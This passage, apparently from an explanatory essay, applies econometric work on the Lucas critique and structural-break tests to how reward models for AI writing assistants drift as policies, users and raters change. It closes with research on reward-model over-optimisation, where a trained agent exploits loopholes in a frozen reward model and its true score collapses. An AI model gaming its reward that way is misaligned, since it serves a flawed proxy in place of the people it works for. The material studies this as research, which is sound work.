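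In the earlier writing-assistant example, $y_t$ is a rater's score for a single draft and $z_t$ is the confidence of its tone. Attentive raters discount a general rise in confidence, so $b=0$, while $c=0.8$. If a release raises the confidence of every draft by 2 units, the intercept falls by 1.6 once raters notice. Until then, they keep using the old value of $m_t$, and the relation holds.

Engle and Hendry's test of 1993 uses this link between the input and the intercept. It has three steps:

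1. Model the input on its own, without the outcome.
2. Use that model to estimate when and how far the input's average or variability moved.
3. Add those movements to the relation between input and outcome, and test whether they help to predict the outcome. If they do, the relation changed along with the input.

Hendry and Santos automate the second step. Their procedure gives every observation its own indicator variable, adds the indicators in batches, and keeps those that are significant. An F-test then checks whether the retained indicators matter for the outcome. In simulations with more than 100 observations, the false alarm rate stayed close to the intended level, even when the input's mean jumped about a hundredfold.

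But the search misses small breaks. When 20 of 100 observations shifted by one standard deviation, it flagged about 5% of those 20, compared with 53% at three standard deviations and 99% at five. It also relies on shifts in averages, because slope shifts are as hard to find here as in ordinary break tests.

### Releases as interventions

A company has an advantage over an economist because it knows when it released each policy. It can measure the tone, length and hedging of each week's drafts, record how much each release changed them, and include those changes in an equation that predicts raters' scores. The raters have to score drafts individually or compare new drafts with old ones, because two drafts from the same release share the change, and it cancels out when they are compared.

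If a release changed the drafts but not the equation, raters still judge the same features in the same way, and the company only has to handle output shift. If the equation broke in a week when the drafts did not change, an outside cause is more likely. If both changed at the same time, coincidence is possible after one release but less plausible after several, especially if the equation changed by the amount the policy's effect predicts. In the example, the intercept should fall by 0.8 for each unit of confidence added, a pattern that newspaper stories would not be expected to produce.

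Unmeasured features can make the test misleading. If a new policy also makes more factual errors and the equation doesn't include a measure of errors, responses with the same tone as before will get lower scores. The intercept will then shift even though raters are applying the same standard.

Passing the test is also weaker evidence than failing it. Engle, Hendry and Richard held, as Vansteenberghe recounts, that data can refute super exogeneity for past changes, but that for all changes it "must remain a conjecture until refuted." Passing the test on three releases that each added 0.2 units of confidence provides little evidence about a release that adds 2. Economists dispute whether the test can detect failures in small samples.

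### Changing predictions on purpose

A developer can deliberately vary a model's behaviour instead of waiting for releases. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) introduces a detector for performative drift, which is change in a data stream caused by the deployed model's own predictions. The detector is named CheckerBoard after the pattern in which it assigns predictions.

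For a yes-or-no task, the method splits the range of one feature into groups. For a fixed period, it predicts "yes" for every case in one group and "no" for every case in the next, then swaps the predictions. At the end of each period, it compares the latest cases with the earliest ones to see which kinds have become more common. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of numbers by rank, checks whether the change depended on the predictions. Drift from outside causes would not be expected to reverse each time the predictions swap.

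Most of the experiments used simulated streams of 100,000 cases. Whenever a case received a particular target prediction, the simulation made similar cases slightly more common. The method detected strong feedback reliably and weak feedback less often, and longer periods between swaps improved detection. With no feedback, it raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs. That rate is often well above the 1% significance level of each test, though Gower-Winter and colleagues consider it low.

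The researchers found no real dataset with known performative drift, so they added simulated feedback to three public ones. On the drinking-water and loan datasets, detection was almost perfect except when the feedback was weakest. On the credit-card fraud dataset, it failed completely because only 0.172% of the cases were fraudulent.

ADWIN, a standard drift detector that monitors the data, found the feedback at all but the weakest setting when paired with a simple classifier, but it cannot distinguish performative drift from other kinds. DDM, another standard detector, monitors the model's errors and did not find the feedback, because the feedback made the classifier more accurate.

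The method has to control most of the traffic. When the deployed model caused feedback, detection fell noticeably once that model handled a quarter of the cases. That model soon brought the data to a stable state, leaving no further change to detect. A company that starts looking a year after launch might therefore find nothing, even if its assistant has greatly changed what users ask for. Outside changes can also make the method fail if they happen more often than the swaps, or if a cluster of cases happens to drift from one group to the other during a period.

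The company could apply this method to the writing assistant by having it write confidently on half of all topics and cautiously on the rest, then swapping the two halves every month. If legal requests grew only in months when legal drafts sounded confident, the policy would be causing input shift. The method counts only which cases arrive, so to detect judgement shift, the company would also need to track ratings of a fixed set of drafts. The company would also knowingly be giving some users the worse style. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate errors may be unethical or impractical, in which case developers need another method.

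### Confidence intervals when the data depend on the model

A company that retrains repeatedly also needs to know how precise its latest estimate is. The usual confidence interval treats the data distribution as given, but in performative prediction the distribution depends partly on the previous model, which had its own sampling errors. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derive intervals that account for those errors as well.

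Let $\hat\theta_t$ be the model after $t$ rounds of retraining with $n$ observations each, and $\theta_t$ the model that the same rounds would give with unlimited data. Under Perdomo and colleagues' convergence condition, $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, and some further regularity conditions, $\sqrt{n}(\hat\theta_t-\theta_t)$ approaches a normal distribution. With one parameter, and with the same sampling variance $s^2$ in every round, its variance simplifies to

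$$V_t = s^2\left(1 + g^2 + g^4 + \dots + g^{2(t-1)}\right),$$

where $g$ is how far the next fit moves when the deployed model moves by one unit. In the biased-coin example $g$ is 0.2, so the correct interval is only about 2% wider than the usual one. If $g$ were 0.9, it would eventually be 2.3 times as wide.

Estimating $g$ requires information about how the data change when the model changes. Li and colleagues propose deploying slightly altered versions alongside the main one, one for each parameter, much as a firm might try slightly different prices in different local markets. If the company assigns these versions at random, differences between their data also provide direct evidence that the model is causing drift. A reward model has far too many parameters to give each its own version, but a company could vary a few summary quantities, such as the weight on tone.

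They also adapt prediction-powered inference, which combines a few human labels with many machine labels. Suppose an AI judge agrees with the reward model on 80% of 10,000 new comparisons. On 500 others from the same period, the judge agrees with the reward model on 79% and people agree with it on 74%. The judge's rate is five points too high, so the corrected estimate of human agreement is 75%. The human labels have to come from the current distribution, because the judge's bias may change with the policy.

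### Randomised releases

The most direct way to find the policy's effect is to randomly assign users to two policies running at the same time. Exam season and newspaper stories then affect both groups, so they shouldn't explain a difference between them. Measuring output shift doesn't require users, because the company can run both policies on the same stored requests. For the other two shifts, what the company learns depends on how it designs the experiment.

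| Design | What to compare | Shift it isolates | How contact between users spoils it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding some users back on the old policy | Requests from the two groups in the same week | Input shift | Held-back users hear what the new assistant can do and change their requests |
| Staggered release | Long-standing and recent users of the same new policy | The part of input or judgement shift that comes from experience | Recent users have already learned from earlier ones |
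| Old and new raters judging the same drafts | Verdicts from people who have used different policies | Judgement shift | Old-policy raters have read the new assistant's drafts elsewhere |

The staggered design comes from Google. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes using long-term experiments to study "ads blindness", a decline in users' inclination to click on ads. The underlying paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that this inclination depended on the quality of the ads users had seen or clicked before. Readers who lose trust in a confident tone after a few bad drafts are a close parallel.

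*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) formally describes the design. The company randomly divides users into cohorts and switches them to the new version one cohort at a time. Each week, it compares the first cohort to switch with the most recent one. Both use the same version in the same week, so the difference measures what users have learned through longer exposure.

This requires many cohorts, so each is small. Sadeghi and colleagues offer an alternative with only two groups. If $T^t$ and $C^t$ are the averages for new-version and old-version users in week $t$, their estimate of learning is

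$$\hat\delta_t = (T^t - T^1) - (C^t - C^1).$$

In a simulation with a true learning rate of 0.33 per day, the two-group method estimated 0.34 with a standard error of 0.05, while the staggered design estimated 0.58 with a standard error of 2.1. But the two-group method counts any change in the version's effect as learning, including a seasonal one.

A change can look successful at first only because users haven't yet learned what it does. When Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on its news page with one that opened the Mail app, clicks on the button rose by 28%, then fell day by day as users discovered that it no longer did what they expected. A writing assistant that wins most comparisons in its first week might also lose its advantage as users learn how it behaves.

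In the third design, chance determines which policy each rater has used, unlike in a simple replacement of contractors with editors. If the company recruited new-policy raters from its keenest customers, it would confuse their enthusiasm with the effect of the policy. The shared drafts should include pairs with one draft from each policy, and raters should not know which policy wrote which. Any remaining difference in verdicts comes from the raters' experience with the policy they used.

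Contact between the two groups usually makes the estimated effect too small. Suppose full exposure to the new policy would lower the weight that raters put on tone from 0.8 to 0.5. If old-policy raters get 30% of that exposure through colleagues' emails, and the weight they put on tone falls in proportion, it drops to 0.71. The company then measures a difference of 0.21 between the groups instead of 0.3. A person with two accounts can also end up in both groups, which has a similar effect.

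The groups in an experiment can influence each other through training data even if their members never meet. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies experiments in which the old and new algorithms both learn from everyone's feedback, and calls the resulting error symbiosis bias. The same bias arises for an assistant if the company retrains both policies with one reward model fitted to comparisons from both groups. Freezing the old policy stops the new policy's data from affecting the held-back users, but the new policy will still learn from data that would not exist after a full release.

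Brennan and colleagues examine three remedies. The first is to let each algorithm learn only from its own users, but this leaves both with less data and may degrade the smaller group's algorithm more. The second also divides the available content between the groups, which has no obvious equivalent for an assistant that writes new text. The third is to randomise whole clusters of similar users, so that most influence stays within a group. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that complete isolation is often infeasible.

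Randomising by cluster reduces spillover between treated and untreated users but doesn't eliminate it. In a country-randomised test on a large recommendation system, the new algorithm promoted recent content. Among the countries that kept the old algorithm, users engaged more with recent content in those whose viewing had overlapped more with the treated countries before the test. For a writing assistant, whole workplaces would be sensible clusters, since colleagues read one another's drafts. But clients outside the workplace would still read its letters, and randomising a few hundred workplaces gives a less precise estimate than randomising the same users individually.

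### Predicting a new rule from small surprises

All these designs measure the effects of a policy that some people have already used. Economists would also like to predict the effects of a rule that nobody has tried. McKay and Wolf (2023) prove in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* that, under certain conditions, they can do this using responses to policy surprises under the old rule. The surprises have to include both immediate changes and announcements of later ones.

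An invented example, simpler than theirs, shows the method. A central bank has been holding its interest rate steady, and a supply shock is about to raise inflation by 2 points this year and 1 point next year. Past surprises show that an extra point on this year's rate lowers this year's inflation by 0.5. A point announced for next year lowers inflation by 0.25 this year and 0.5 next year. The bank wants to know what would happen if it instead raised the rate by twice the rise in inflation. Economists look for an immediate rise $s_0$ and an announced rise $s_1$ that satisfy this rule in both years:

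$$s_0 = 2\,(2 - 0.5\,s_0 - 0.25\,s_1), \qquad s_1 = 2\,(1 - 0.5\,s_1).$$

The solution is $s_0=1.75$ and $s_1=1$, so inflation rises by 0.875 points this year and 0.5 next year. In an older method by the economists Christopher Sims and Tao Zha, people are surprised anew each year, so they don't expect next year's rise. As a result, the method wrongly predicts that inflation will rise by 1 point this year.

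The proof requires that people care only about the current and expected path of the interest rate, not whether a rule or a surprise produced it. It also requires responses to be linear, so that doubling a surprise doubles its effect. An exact answer generally requires a separate surprise for every future date, but McKay and Wolf find the best approximation they can with a few. Using two series of past monetary surprises, they closely approximate several alternative rules for responding to an investment shock, but not a fixed interest rate.

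Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, found that past surprises in monetary policy mostly involve short-lived changes in interest rates. Evidence from these changes was nearly enough to answer two of their three questions. It could not settle the third, which was whether the central bank could have lowered inflation after mid-2021 by promising higher rates later. Standard models predicted that it could, with little or no short-run loss of output, while a model in which firms respond weakly to the distant future predicted that the promise would fail. Both kinds of model fitted the evidence on short-lived changes.

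A surprise may also carry news of later changes that would have happened anyway. *Control VAR* (2025) explains that its measured effect then includes the effects of those changes. Even without this problem, the estimated responses are uncertain. In simulations, *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* found that treating the estimates as exact gave a median expected regret (the loss compared with the best possible decision) three to almost eight times that of a method that allowed for the uncertainty.

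An AI company can create surprises more easily than a central bank, because it can randomise small changes across millions of users. McKay and Wolf's conditions are plausible for some features, such as a daily message limit, which probably matters to users only because it determines how many messages they can send now and later. A company could therefore make small changes to the limit, some immediate and some announced in advance, and use the responses to predict how users would respond to a new rule for setting it. The changes would still need to be small, since a user who runs out of messages halfway through a legal letter may leave.

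The conditions fail for a confident tone, because what readers infer from it depends on the policy. McKay and Wolf exclude models of this kind and name Lucas's work as an example. According to *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024), the method works if people see a change as a small disturbance within a stable regime, but not if the change alters how they make decisions.

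In the earlier example, if the company secretly adds 0.1 units of confidence for a day, raters' scores rise by 0.08. Scaling this up predicts that a permanent rise of 2 units would add 1.6 points, but the gain disappears once readers have noticed the change. More one-day trials would make the prediction more precise without correcting this error. To measure the lasting effect, the company has to leave some users on the new policy long enough for them to learn how it writes.

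## What happened to economic models when government policy changed

Economists can't randomly assign people to different central banks, so they have looked in historical data for the effect Lucas described. They pick a date when a government changed its policy rule and check whether equations fitted under the old rule still held afterwards. Most of these studies found no structural break. Economists disagree about whether people's behaviour stayed the same or the tests were too weak to detect a change.

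### Searches that found little

Lucas wrote his critique in the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment were both high and the large Keynesian models forecast badly. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017) describes how the economists behind those models replied. Older Keynesians such as Franco Modigliani and Robert Solow accepted that people could react to government policy, but they wanted Lucas's supporters to prove that this mattered in practice. Edmond Malinvaud argued that people take account of a change in government policy only when it affects them directly. Younger Keynesians, including Alan Blinder and Robert Gordon, tested their equations for the instability Lucas predicted and concluded there was none. They blamed the bad forecasts on supply shocks that the models had left out, such as jumps in the price of oil.

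Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper. They classified each article by type, its reason for citing Lucas and the evidence it gave, and found virtually no evidence for the critique. They also tested an equation that predicts money demand, or how much money people hold, in the United Kingdom. The equation passed tests of super exogeneity, and they report that many other studies found similar results for other relations.

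A later meta-analysis of the published results, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), found that support for the critique seemed to come from badly specified models and from the way researchers treated expectations. That support disappeared when the analysis discounted the questionable models, so the conclusion depends on which models one considers questionable. Neither review could determine how often the tests would have detected a real effect.

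### Hendry's explanation

Hendry attributes the forecast failures of economic models to location shifts, which are changes in the average, rather than to the changes in how people respond to government policy that Lucas described. He splits a forecast error into eight parts. Six come from changes, misspecification and estimation errors, each affecting either the average or the slopes. The other two are mistakes in the latest data and future shocks. Most of these parts average zero. In a well-specified model with accurate data, only a location shift makes forecasts keep missing in the same direction.

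However, changed expectations can cause a location shift. In Lucas's price example, once people expect higher inflation, output is lower than the old equation predicts at every level of inflation. So a run of errors in the same direction is consistent with his argument, though other events can also cause one.

Hendry also doubts that people form expectations in the way the critique requires. When breaks are frequent and unforeseeable, nobody can know the correct forecasting model. He suggests that sensible people would use the kind of rule that does well in forecasting competitions because its forecasts recover quickly after a break, such as expecting next year's inflation to equal this year's. People can keep using such a rule when the central bank changes its behaviour, although its forecasts will change. An economist whose equation includes past inflation may then see no break.

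This defence is weaker for a reward model. Suppose a reader always judges confident drafts by how the last ten turned out. The weight they give to tone then changes with those outcomes, even though their learning rule stays the same. An economist could add the ten outcomes to the equation, but a standard reward model takes only the request and the draft as input, so the relation it learned between tone and preference no longer holds.

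Hendry found that slope shifts are hard to detect. If tests usually miss them, the many studies that found none are weak evidence that none occurred.

### Whether the tests could have found a break

In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) simulated an economy in which the critique holds by construction, using a real business cycle model where households and firms plan ahead. In small samples, the super exogeneity test could not detect that the critique applied. Economists usually have small samples, so the passes that Ericsson and Irons recorded may be weak evidence against the critique.

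Rudebusch (2002) reached a different conclusion in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, using models estimated from American data. In each simulation, the central bank changed its rule halfway through, by roughly as much as economists think the US Federal Reserve did around 1980. In one estimate he used, the Fed raised interest rates by 0.81 points for each point of inflation before 1980, and by 1.53 points after 1987.

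Rudebusch then analysed the data as an economist who ignores expectations would. He fitted backward-looking equations, which predict output and inflation from their past values and past interest rates, to 120 quarters before the change and 120 after it. He used Chow's test to check for a break at the known date, and assumed that people recognised the new rule immediately, which made a break as easy to find as possible. He ran the test on 5,000 samples for each combination of three forward-looking models and three changes of rule. The median detection rate was 6%, close to the 5% rate of false alarms expected when nothing has changed.

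Rudebusch argued that this was not mainly due to a weak test, because the coefficients themselves barely moved. The sum of the coefficients on past inflation, which economists often use to measure inflation's persistence, varied by only 0.04, 0.18 and 0.13 in the three models across six policy rules. Similar tests had also found breaks in the Fed's own rule and in several other economic models, so they could detect at least some breaks. He criticised Lindé for using a type of model that matches real economies poorly and for studying simple equations of little current interest.

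Two of Rudebusch's choices made a break less likely. He raised the early rule's response to inflation from 0.81 to 1.1 because his method required the economy to be stable under each rule. He also left out constant terms, although he noted that a lower inflation target would shift them and called this an "obvious Lucas critique effect". By Hendry's reasoning, a shift in the constant terms is the change a test would find most easily.

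*The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (Lubik and Surico, 2006) questioned the assumption of stability under the early rule. In its simulations, the central bank at first responds so weakly to inflation that many different paths of the economy are consistent with people's expectations. Once the bank responds strongly, only one path remains, the economy becomes much less volatile, and the typical error in the backward-looking inflation equation falls from 1.55 to 0.65.

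Chow's test assumes that errors are equally large before and after the break, so it can miss a change in coefficients when the noise falls. The average squared error was 2.40 in the early years and 0.42 in the later ones. Suppose using the old coefficients in the later years raises their average squared error by a quarter, to 0.53. That is a substantial loss of accuracy for a calm period, but the test judges the increase of 0.11 against the average across both periods, about 1.56, so it looks small. Lubik and Surico corrected for this by scaling each period by its own noise.

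| Simulation | Quarters before and after | Breaks found, output | Breaks found, inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudebusch, estimated models | 120 and 120 | 6–16% | 4–13% |
| Rudebusch, output about twice as sensitive to interest rates | 120 and 120 | 7–45% | 4–9% |
| Lubik and Surico, Chow's test | 82 and 61 | 3% | 9% |
| Lubik and Surico, corrected for noise | 82 and 61 | 17% | 45% |
| Lubik and Surico, corrected, longer samples | 150 and 150 | 12% | 78% |

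The same simulations weaken one of Rudebusch's arguments. Chow's test detected the change in the central bank's rule in 91% of Lubik and Surico's samples, but detected the resulting change in the inflation equation in only 9%. A test can therefore be good at detecting a new policy rule and still miss how people respond to it.

On American data from 1960 to 2005, Chow's test again found no break in the output or inflation equations. The corrected test found breaks in both and in the interest-rate equation. The estimated dates were late 1980 for interest rates, 1981 for inflation and 1983 for output. This order fits Lucas's account, but a break that follows a new rule by a year or more may have another cause.

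Lubik and Surico acknowledge that their results depend on their model. When they simulated a change between two rules that both kept the economy stable, even the corrected test detected the break in inflation in only 23% of samples. The disagreement with Rudebusch is therefore about how the Fed behaved before 1980 as well as which test to use. If the Fed's early rule was too weak to anchor expectations, the change was large, and tests that ignore the fall in noise would have missed most of its effect.

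A company checking its reward model may have the same statistical problem, although it can collect more than 143 observations. If professional editors replace hurried contractors, scores for individual drafts become less noisy, and a test that doesn't correct for this could miss a change in what the evaluators value.

### Models built to survive a change of rule

Lucas's critique encouraged economists to build models from people's goals and expectations, hoping that the models' parameters would stay the same when policy changed. *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999) tested whether such models were more stable by comparing forward-looking and backward-looking versions of two standard equations, one for inflation and one for output.

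The backward-looking equations explained 81% of the variation in inflation and 90% of the variation in output. The forward-looking versions scored slightly below zero on the same measure, meaning they did worse than always predicting the average. The measure is less suitable for the method used to estimate the forward-looking versions, but the gap is very large. Estrella and Fuhrer concluded that some forward-looking models may also be less stable when the policy rule changes.

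A model of people's goals can be wrong about what they want, what limits them or how they form expectations, and any of these errors can make its parameters shift under a new rule. The earlier Model B has the same risk. It calculates the weight on tone from how noisy the policy's tone is, which assumes that raters notice a change and adjust correctly. If they adjust only half as much as they should, or start to distrust every confident draft, Model B may predict their choices worse than an ordinary reward model.

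Estrella and Fuhrer's work also illustrates how little historical data can reveal about a policy change. They fitted an equation for the Fed's interest-rate decisions to data up to the third quarter of 1979, when Paul Volcker became its chairman. The equation's typical error rose from 0.77 percentage points before that date to 1.85 afterwards. Yet one formal test for a break at that date gave p-values of 0.05 and 0.08 for two versions of the equation, and another gave 0.20 and 0.26. Estrella and Fuhrer assumed a break anyway because they knew the Fed had changed its procedures that October.

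### A relation that faded because government policy worked

In recent decades, the Phillips curve has looked flatter, meaning that inflation seems to respond less to the state of the economy. As Vansteenberghe recounts, the economists Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro argued in 2020 that successful monetary policy can make the curve look flatter.

A simple example shows how. Suppose inflation rises by 0.5 points for each point that output exceeds its trend, and that supply shocks with a variance of 1 also push it up or down. The central bank cools the economy by 0.4 points for each point of a supply shock. Output also moves with swings in demand, which have variance $v$. A regression of inflation on output will then estimate a slope of

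$$0.5 - \frac{0.4}{0.16 + v}.$$

When demand swings are large, with $v=4$, the estimate is 0.40, close to the true slope of 0.5. If the bank learns to offset most of these swings and $v$ falls to 0.64, the estimate is zero. The true slope is still 0.5, so the bank would be wrong to conclude that inflation no longer responds to output. The estimate is too low because the bank's response to supply shocks lowers output when inflation is high. That response accounts for about 4% of the variance in output when $v=4$, but 20% when $v=0.64$, which is enough to cancel the true slope in the estimate.

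Unlike in Lucas's examples, nobody has to change their beliefs for this to happen, because the regression coefficient depends on the policy rule even though people's behaviour doesn't.

Retraining a reward model could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose training removes nearly all factual errors from the writing assistant's drafts, and the few that remain occur mostly in ambitious drafts that raters like for other reasons. A reward model fitted to the new comparisons may barely penalize errors. Training a policy on it would do less to discourage them, even though raters dislike errors as much as before. Keeping some older comparisons, or adding pairs that differ only by one error, would provide the missing evidence that raters dislike errors.

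### School grants and stock prices

Evidence from outside macroeconomics allows closer comparisons. In 1997, Mexico's Progresa programme began a randomised experiment that paid poor rural families for meeting conditions such as sending their children to school. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin used the experiment to test a structural model, which derives families' choices from their goals and constraints. *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods* (Chen, 2018) compared that model's predictions with those of five machine-learning methods that contain no theory of how families decide.

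All five machine-learning methods predicted school attendance one period ahead with smaller average errors than the structural model. Their largest error for any of eight groups of children was 6.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the structural model. In long simulations, however, the structural model stayed within 10 points of actual attendance, while some of the machine-learning methods were off by as much as 30.

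Chen concludes that the programme did little or no harm to the machine-learning predictions. This may be because a grant resembles differences already in the data, where families vary in income and in what their children could earn by working. The long simulations do not clearly support Lucas either. Chen attributes their large errors to poor predictions of household income and pregnancy, which accumulated over the years, rather than to families changing how they make decisions.

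Stock markets provide clearer evidence that people respond to a published prediction. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), finance researchers David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 company characteristics that earlier papers had found to predict stock returns. An investor could have profited by buying the shares that a characteristic favoured and betting against the others. Compared with the period each original study covered, these profits were 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

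Some of the original patterns were partly luck, and that part would have disappeared in new data whether or not anyone read the paper. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26% decline as the most that luck could explain. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the patterns and traded on them, which reduced the profits but did not eliminate them.

A company could run the same test on a reward model. It would measure accuracy on held-out comparisons from the training period, then on new comparisons collected just before the new policy's release, and again after users have had time to adapt. A fall in accuracy before the release can't be a response to the new policy. A further fall afterwards could be a response, although the company would have to separate changes in judgement from changes in requests and outputs. Investors have more reason to react than raters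 do, because they can profit from noticing a pattern before others.

### Three habits of forecasters

Lucas saw signs in forecasters' practices that the relations in their models were unstable. If the parameters were fixed, every additional observation would make the estimates more precise. Yet forecasters rarely checked their models against data from before 1947, although annual figures going back to 1929 were easy to get. They often re-estimated important equations, but the estimates did not keep getting more precise. When an equation had predicted too high for several periods, they lowered its intercept by the average error.

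Lucas did not criticise these habits, since it would be foolish to keep using an equation that no longer fits. The Wharton model, one of the leading models of the time, gave better forecasts with these corrections than with its published equations alone. But he took the habits as a sign that the parameters drifted, and that simulations of a new policy rule could not be trusted because they assumed fixed parameters. Each habit has a counterpart in work on reward models, though this comparison is an inference and nobody has validated the habits as warning signs.

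| Forecasters' habit | Reward-model counterpart | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring older data | Leaving old comparisons out of retraining | New rating guidelines, poor early labels, cost |
| Frequent refitting | Retraining with nearly every release | New kinds of output that raters judge by the same standard |
| Correcting the intercept | Adding a fixed penalty or bonus after one-sided errors | A reward model that was wrong from the start |

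Discarding old comparisons is the least reliable sign, because developers have many ordinary reasons to do it. The company can learn more by training one reward model with the old data and one without it, then testing both on fresh comparisons. If the old data lowers accuracy, the old and new comparisons may reflect different rater preferences. The earlier results for Meta's social chat characters gave no sign of such a difference.

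Frequent retraining is also ambiguous evidence, because a shift in the model's outputs can be enough to make it necessary, as it was for Llama 2. Lucas's point about precision suggests a better check, which is to compare changes in the estimated weights with their standard errors. Suppose the estimated weight on confident tone is 0.80 after one release, 0.71 after the next and 0.62 after a third, each from a separate batch and with a standard error of 0.02. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.03 between two such estimates, so successive falls of 0.09 suggest real change. A series such as 0.80, 0.78 and 0.81 would be consistent with chance.

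One-sided errors are the most useful of the three signs. If a reward model were equally likely to overrate or underrate the new drafts each week, eight weekly errors in the same direction would occur less than 1% of the time. This assumes the errors are independent, which they may not be if the same raters judge every batch.

Correcting such errors can hide the problem that caused them. In the earlier example, new drafts sounded two units more confident. The reward model gave confidence a weight of 0.8 and readers gave it 0.5, so the model predicted that the new draft would win 83% of the time, when it actually won 73%. Deducting 0.6 points from every new draft makes the prediction correct, but the policy still gains 0.8 points for each further unit of confidence, so training continues to favour confidence too strongly. If the next version adds another unit and the deduction stays the same,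 the reward model predicts that readers will choose the new draft 86% of the time, but they choose it 82% of the time. Because the weight would still be wrong, the company would have to correct the score again after every release.

### The missing money

The breakdown of American money-demand equations provides a real test of these signs. In 1973, the economist Stephen Goldfeld found that a standard equation, fitted to data from 1952 onwards, worked well and seemed stable. From 1974, such equations overestimated how much money Americans would hold, and they continued to do so for years. Goldfeld called his 1976 paper on the problem *The Case of the Missing Money*.

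One-sided errors revealed the problem only once the forecasts had begun to go wrong. The burst of refitting also came after the failure, as economists looked for an equation that could explain it. Ignoring older data would not have been a useful warning either, because Goldfeld's sample left out the years before 1952 throughout the period when the equation worked.

Even that sign did not show what caused the change. A common explanation is that high interest rates encouraged firms to manage cash more carefully and new financial services let them get by with less of it. Firms had changed their behaviour, but not necessarily because the central bank had adopted a new rule. A company that sees the same pattern in its reward model's errors should suspect a break but not assume that the latest release caused it.

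### Changes too small to notice

Even if Lucas is right, economists might find few breaks when most changes in government policy are small. The economists Eric Leeper and Tao Zha made this argument in 2003. They called an intervention modest if it is too small to change people's beliefs about the central bank's rule. People treat such an intervention as part of the bank's normal variation, so equations fitted to past data can still predict its effects. Lubik and Surico suggest this as one reason the corrected test seldom found a break in their output equation.

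*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* used the idea in October 2026 to define when one of its methods is credible. The method chooses a path for the interest rate and assumes that each step surprises the public, who keep expecting the central bank to follow its old rule. This is reasonable for small changes over a short time, but if the bank keeps departing from its rule in the same way, people will eventually learn what it is doing. The path chosen for 2006 and 2007 required large surprises for several quarters in a row, which made the assumption less believable.

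The total matters because it can be unusual even when no single surprise is. Suppose a bank's quarterly surprises are independent and normally have a standard deviation of 0.25 points. A rise of 0.25 points in one quarter is unremarkable. But eight such rises add up to 2 points, while the total of eight ordinary surprises has a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. An attentive observer would conclude that the rule had probably changed.

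Small updates to an AI policy may go unnoticed in the same way. This is an inference from monetary policy, and evidence on interest rates cannot establish how readers respond to writing style. If each release makes the writing assistant's drafts 0.1 units more confident, readers may not notice the change from one month to the next. The old comparisons would then keep predicting readers' choices for some time.

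But the updates are unlikely to stay modest in total, because repeated training against the same frozen reward model tends to push the policy the same way each time. A central bank's surprises, by contrast, go in both directions. After 20 releases, the drafts would be 2 units more confident. Once readers' weight on tone had fallen to 0.5, a reward model that still used 0.8 would overrate these drafts by 0.6 points compared with the first version's.

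Readers might adapt gradually, or all at once after a newspaper reports a serious mistake. Gradual adaptation would be hard to date with a break test, and a company that compared only consecutive releases might miss it. Comparing each new version with a fixed early one, using readers who know the current assistant well, would show how much the small changes had added up.

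## Experiments that hold human judgement fixed

In the historical record, new policy rules, changes in people's behaviour and outside shocks all occur together. Researchers who study reward models can separate them, and most do so by replacing people with a fixed standard, such as a game's score or a large "gold" reward model whose scores are defined as correct. With a gold model, they train a smaller reward model on the gold model's choices, train a policy on the smaller model's scores, and score the policy's outputs with the gold model.

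These experiments measure output shift alone. The requests usually come from a fixed dataset, so there is no input shift. There is no judgement shift either, because the gold model scores a given answer the same way whichever policy wrote it. If the gold score falls while the smaller model's score rises, the new outputs have exposed errors in the smaller model.

A gold model's judgements are fixed, whereas people can learn to distrust a confident tone, so these results don't show how people would adapt. They also don't set a minimum for the total damage after release, because adaptation can help as well as harm, as it did in the biased-coin example.

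### Over-optimisation curves

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reported the Atari collapse that Leike and colleagues discussed. In most runs, a program compared pairs of 1.7-second clips of play and picked the one with more reward in the game. The reward model and the agent normally learned together, with the program labelling clips of the agent's latest play.

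The researchers froze the final reward model from their best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch, without further labels. The new agent's game score collapsed, even though the rules of the game had not changed. Nobody was labelling the agent's play, so the loopholes it found in the reward model went uncorrected.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this decline unfolds in language models. Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. Reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from its choices. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one, the gold score $R$ followed

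$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad\text{for best-of-N sampling},$$

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) \quad\text{for reinforcement learning}.$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the early gains and $\beta$ reflects how quickly errors erode them. With best-of-N sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ therefore doubles both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per request, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

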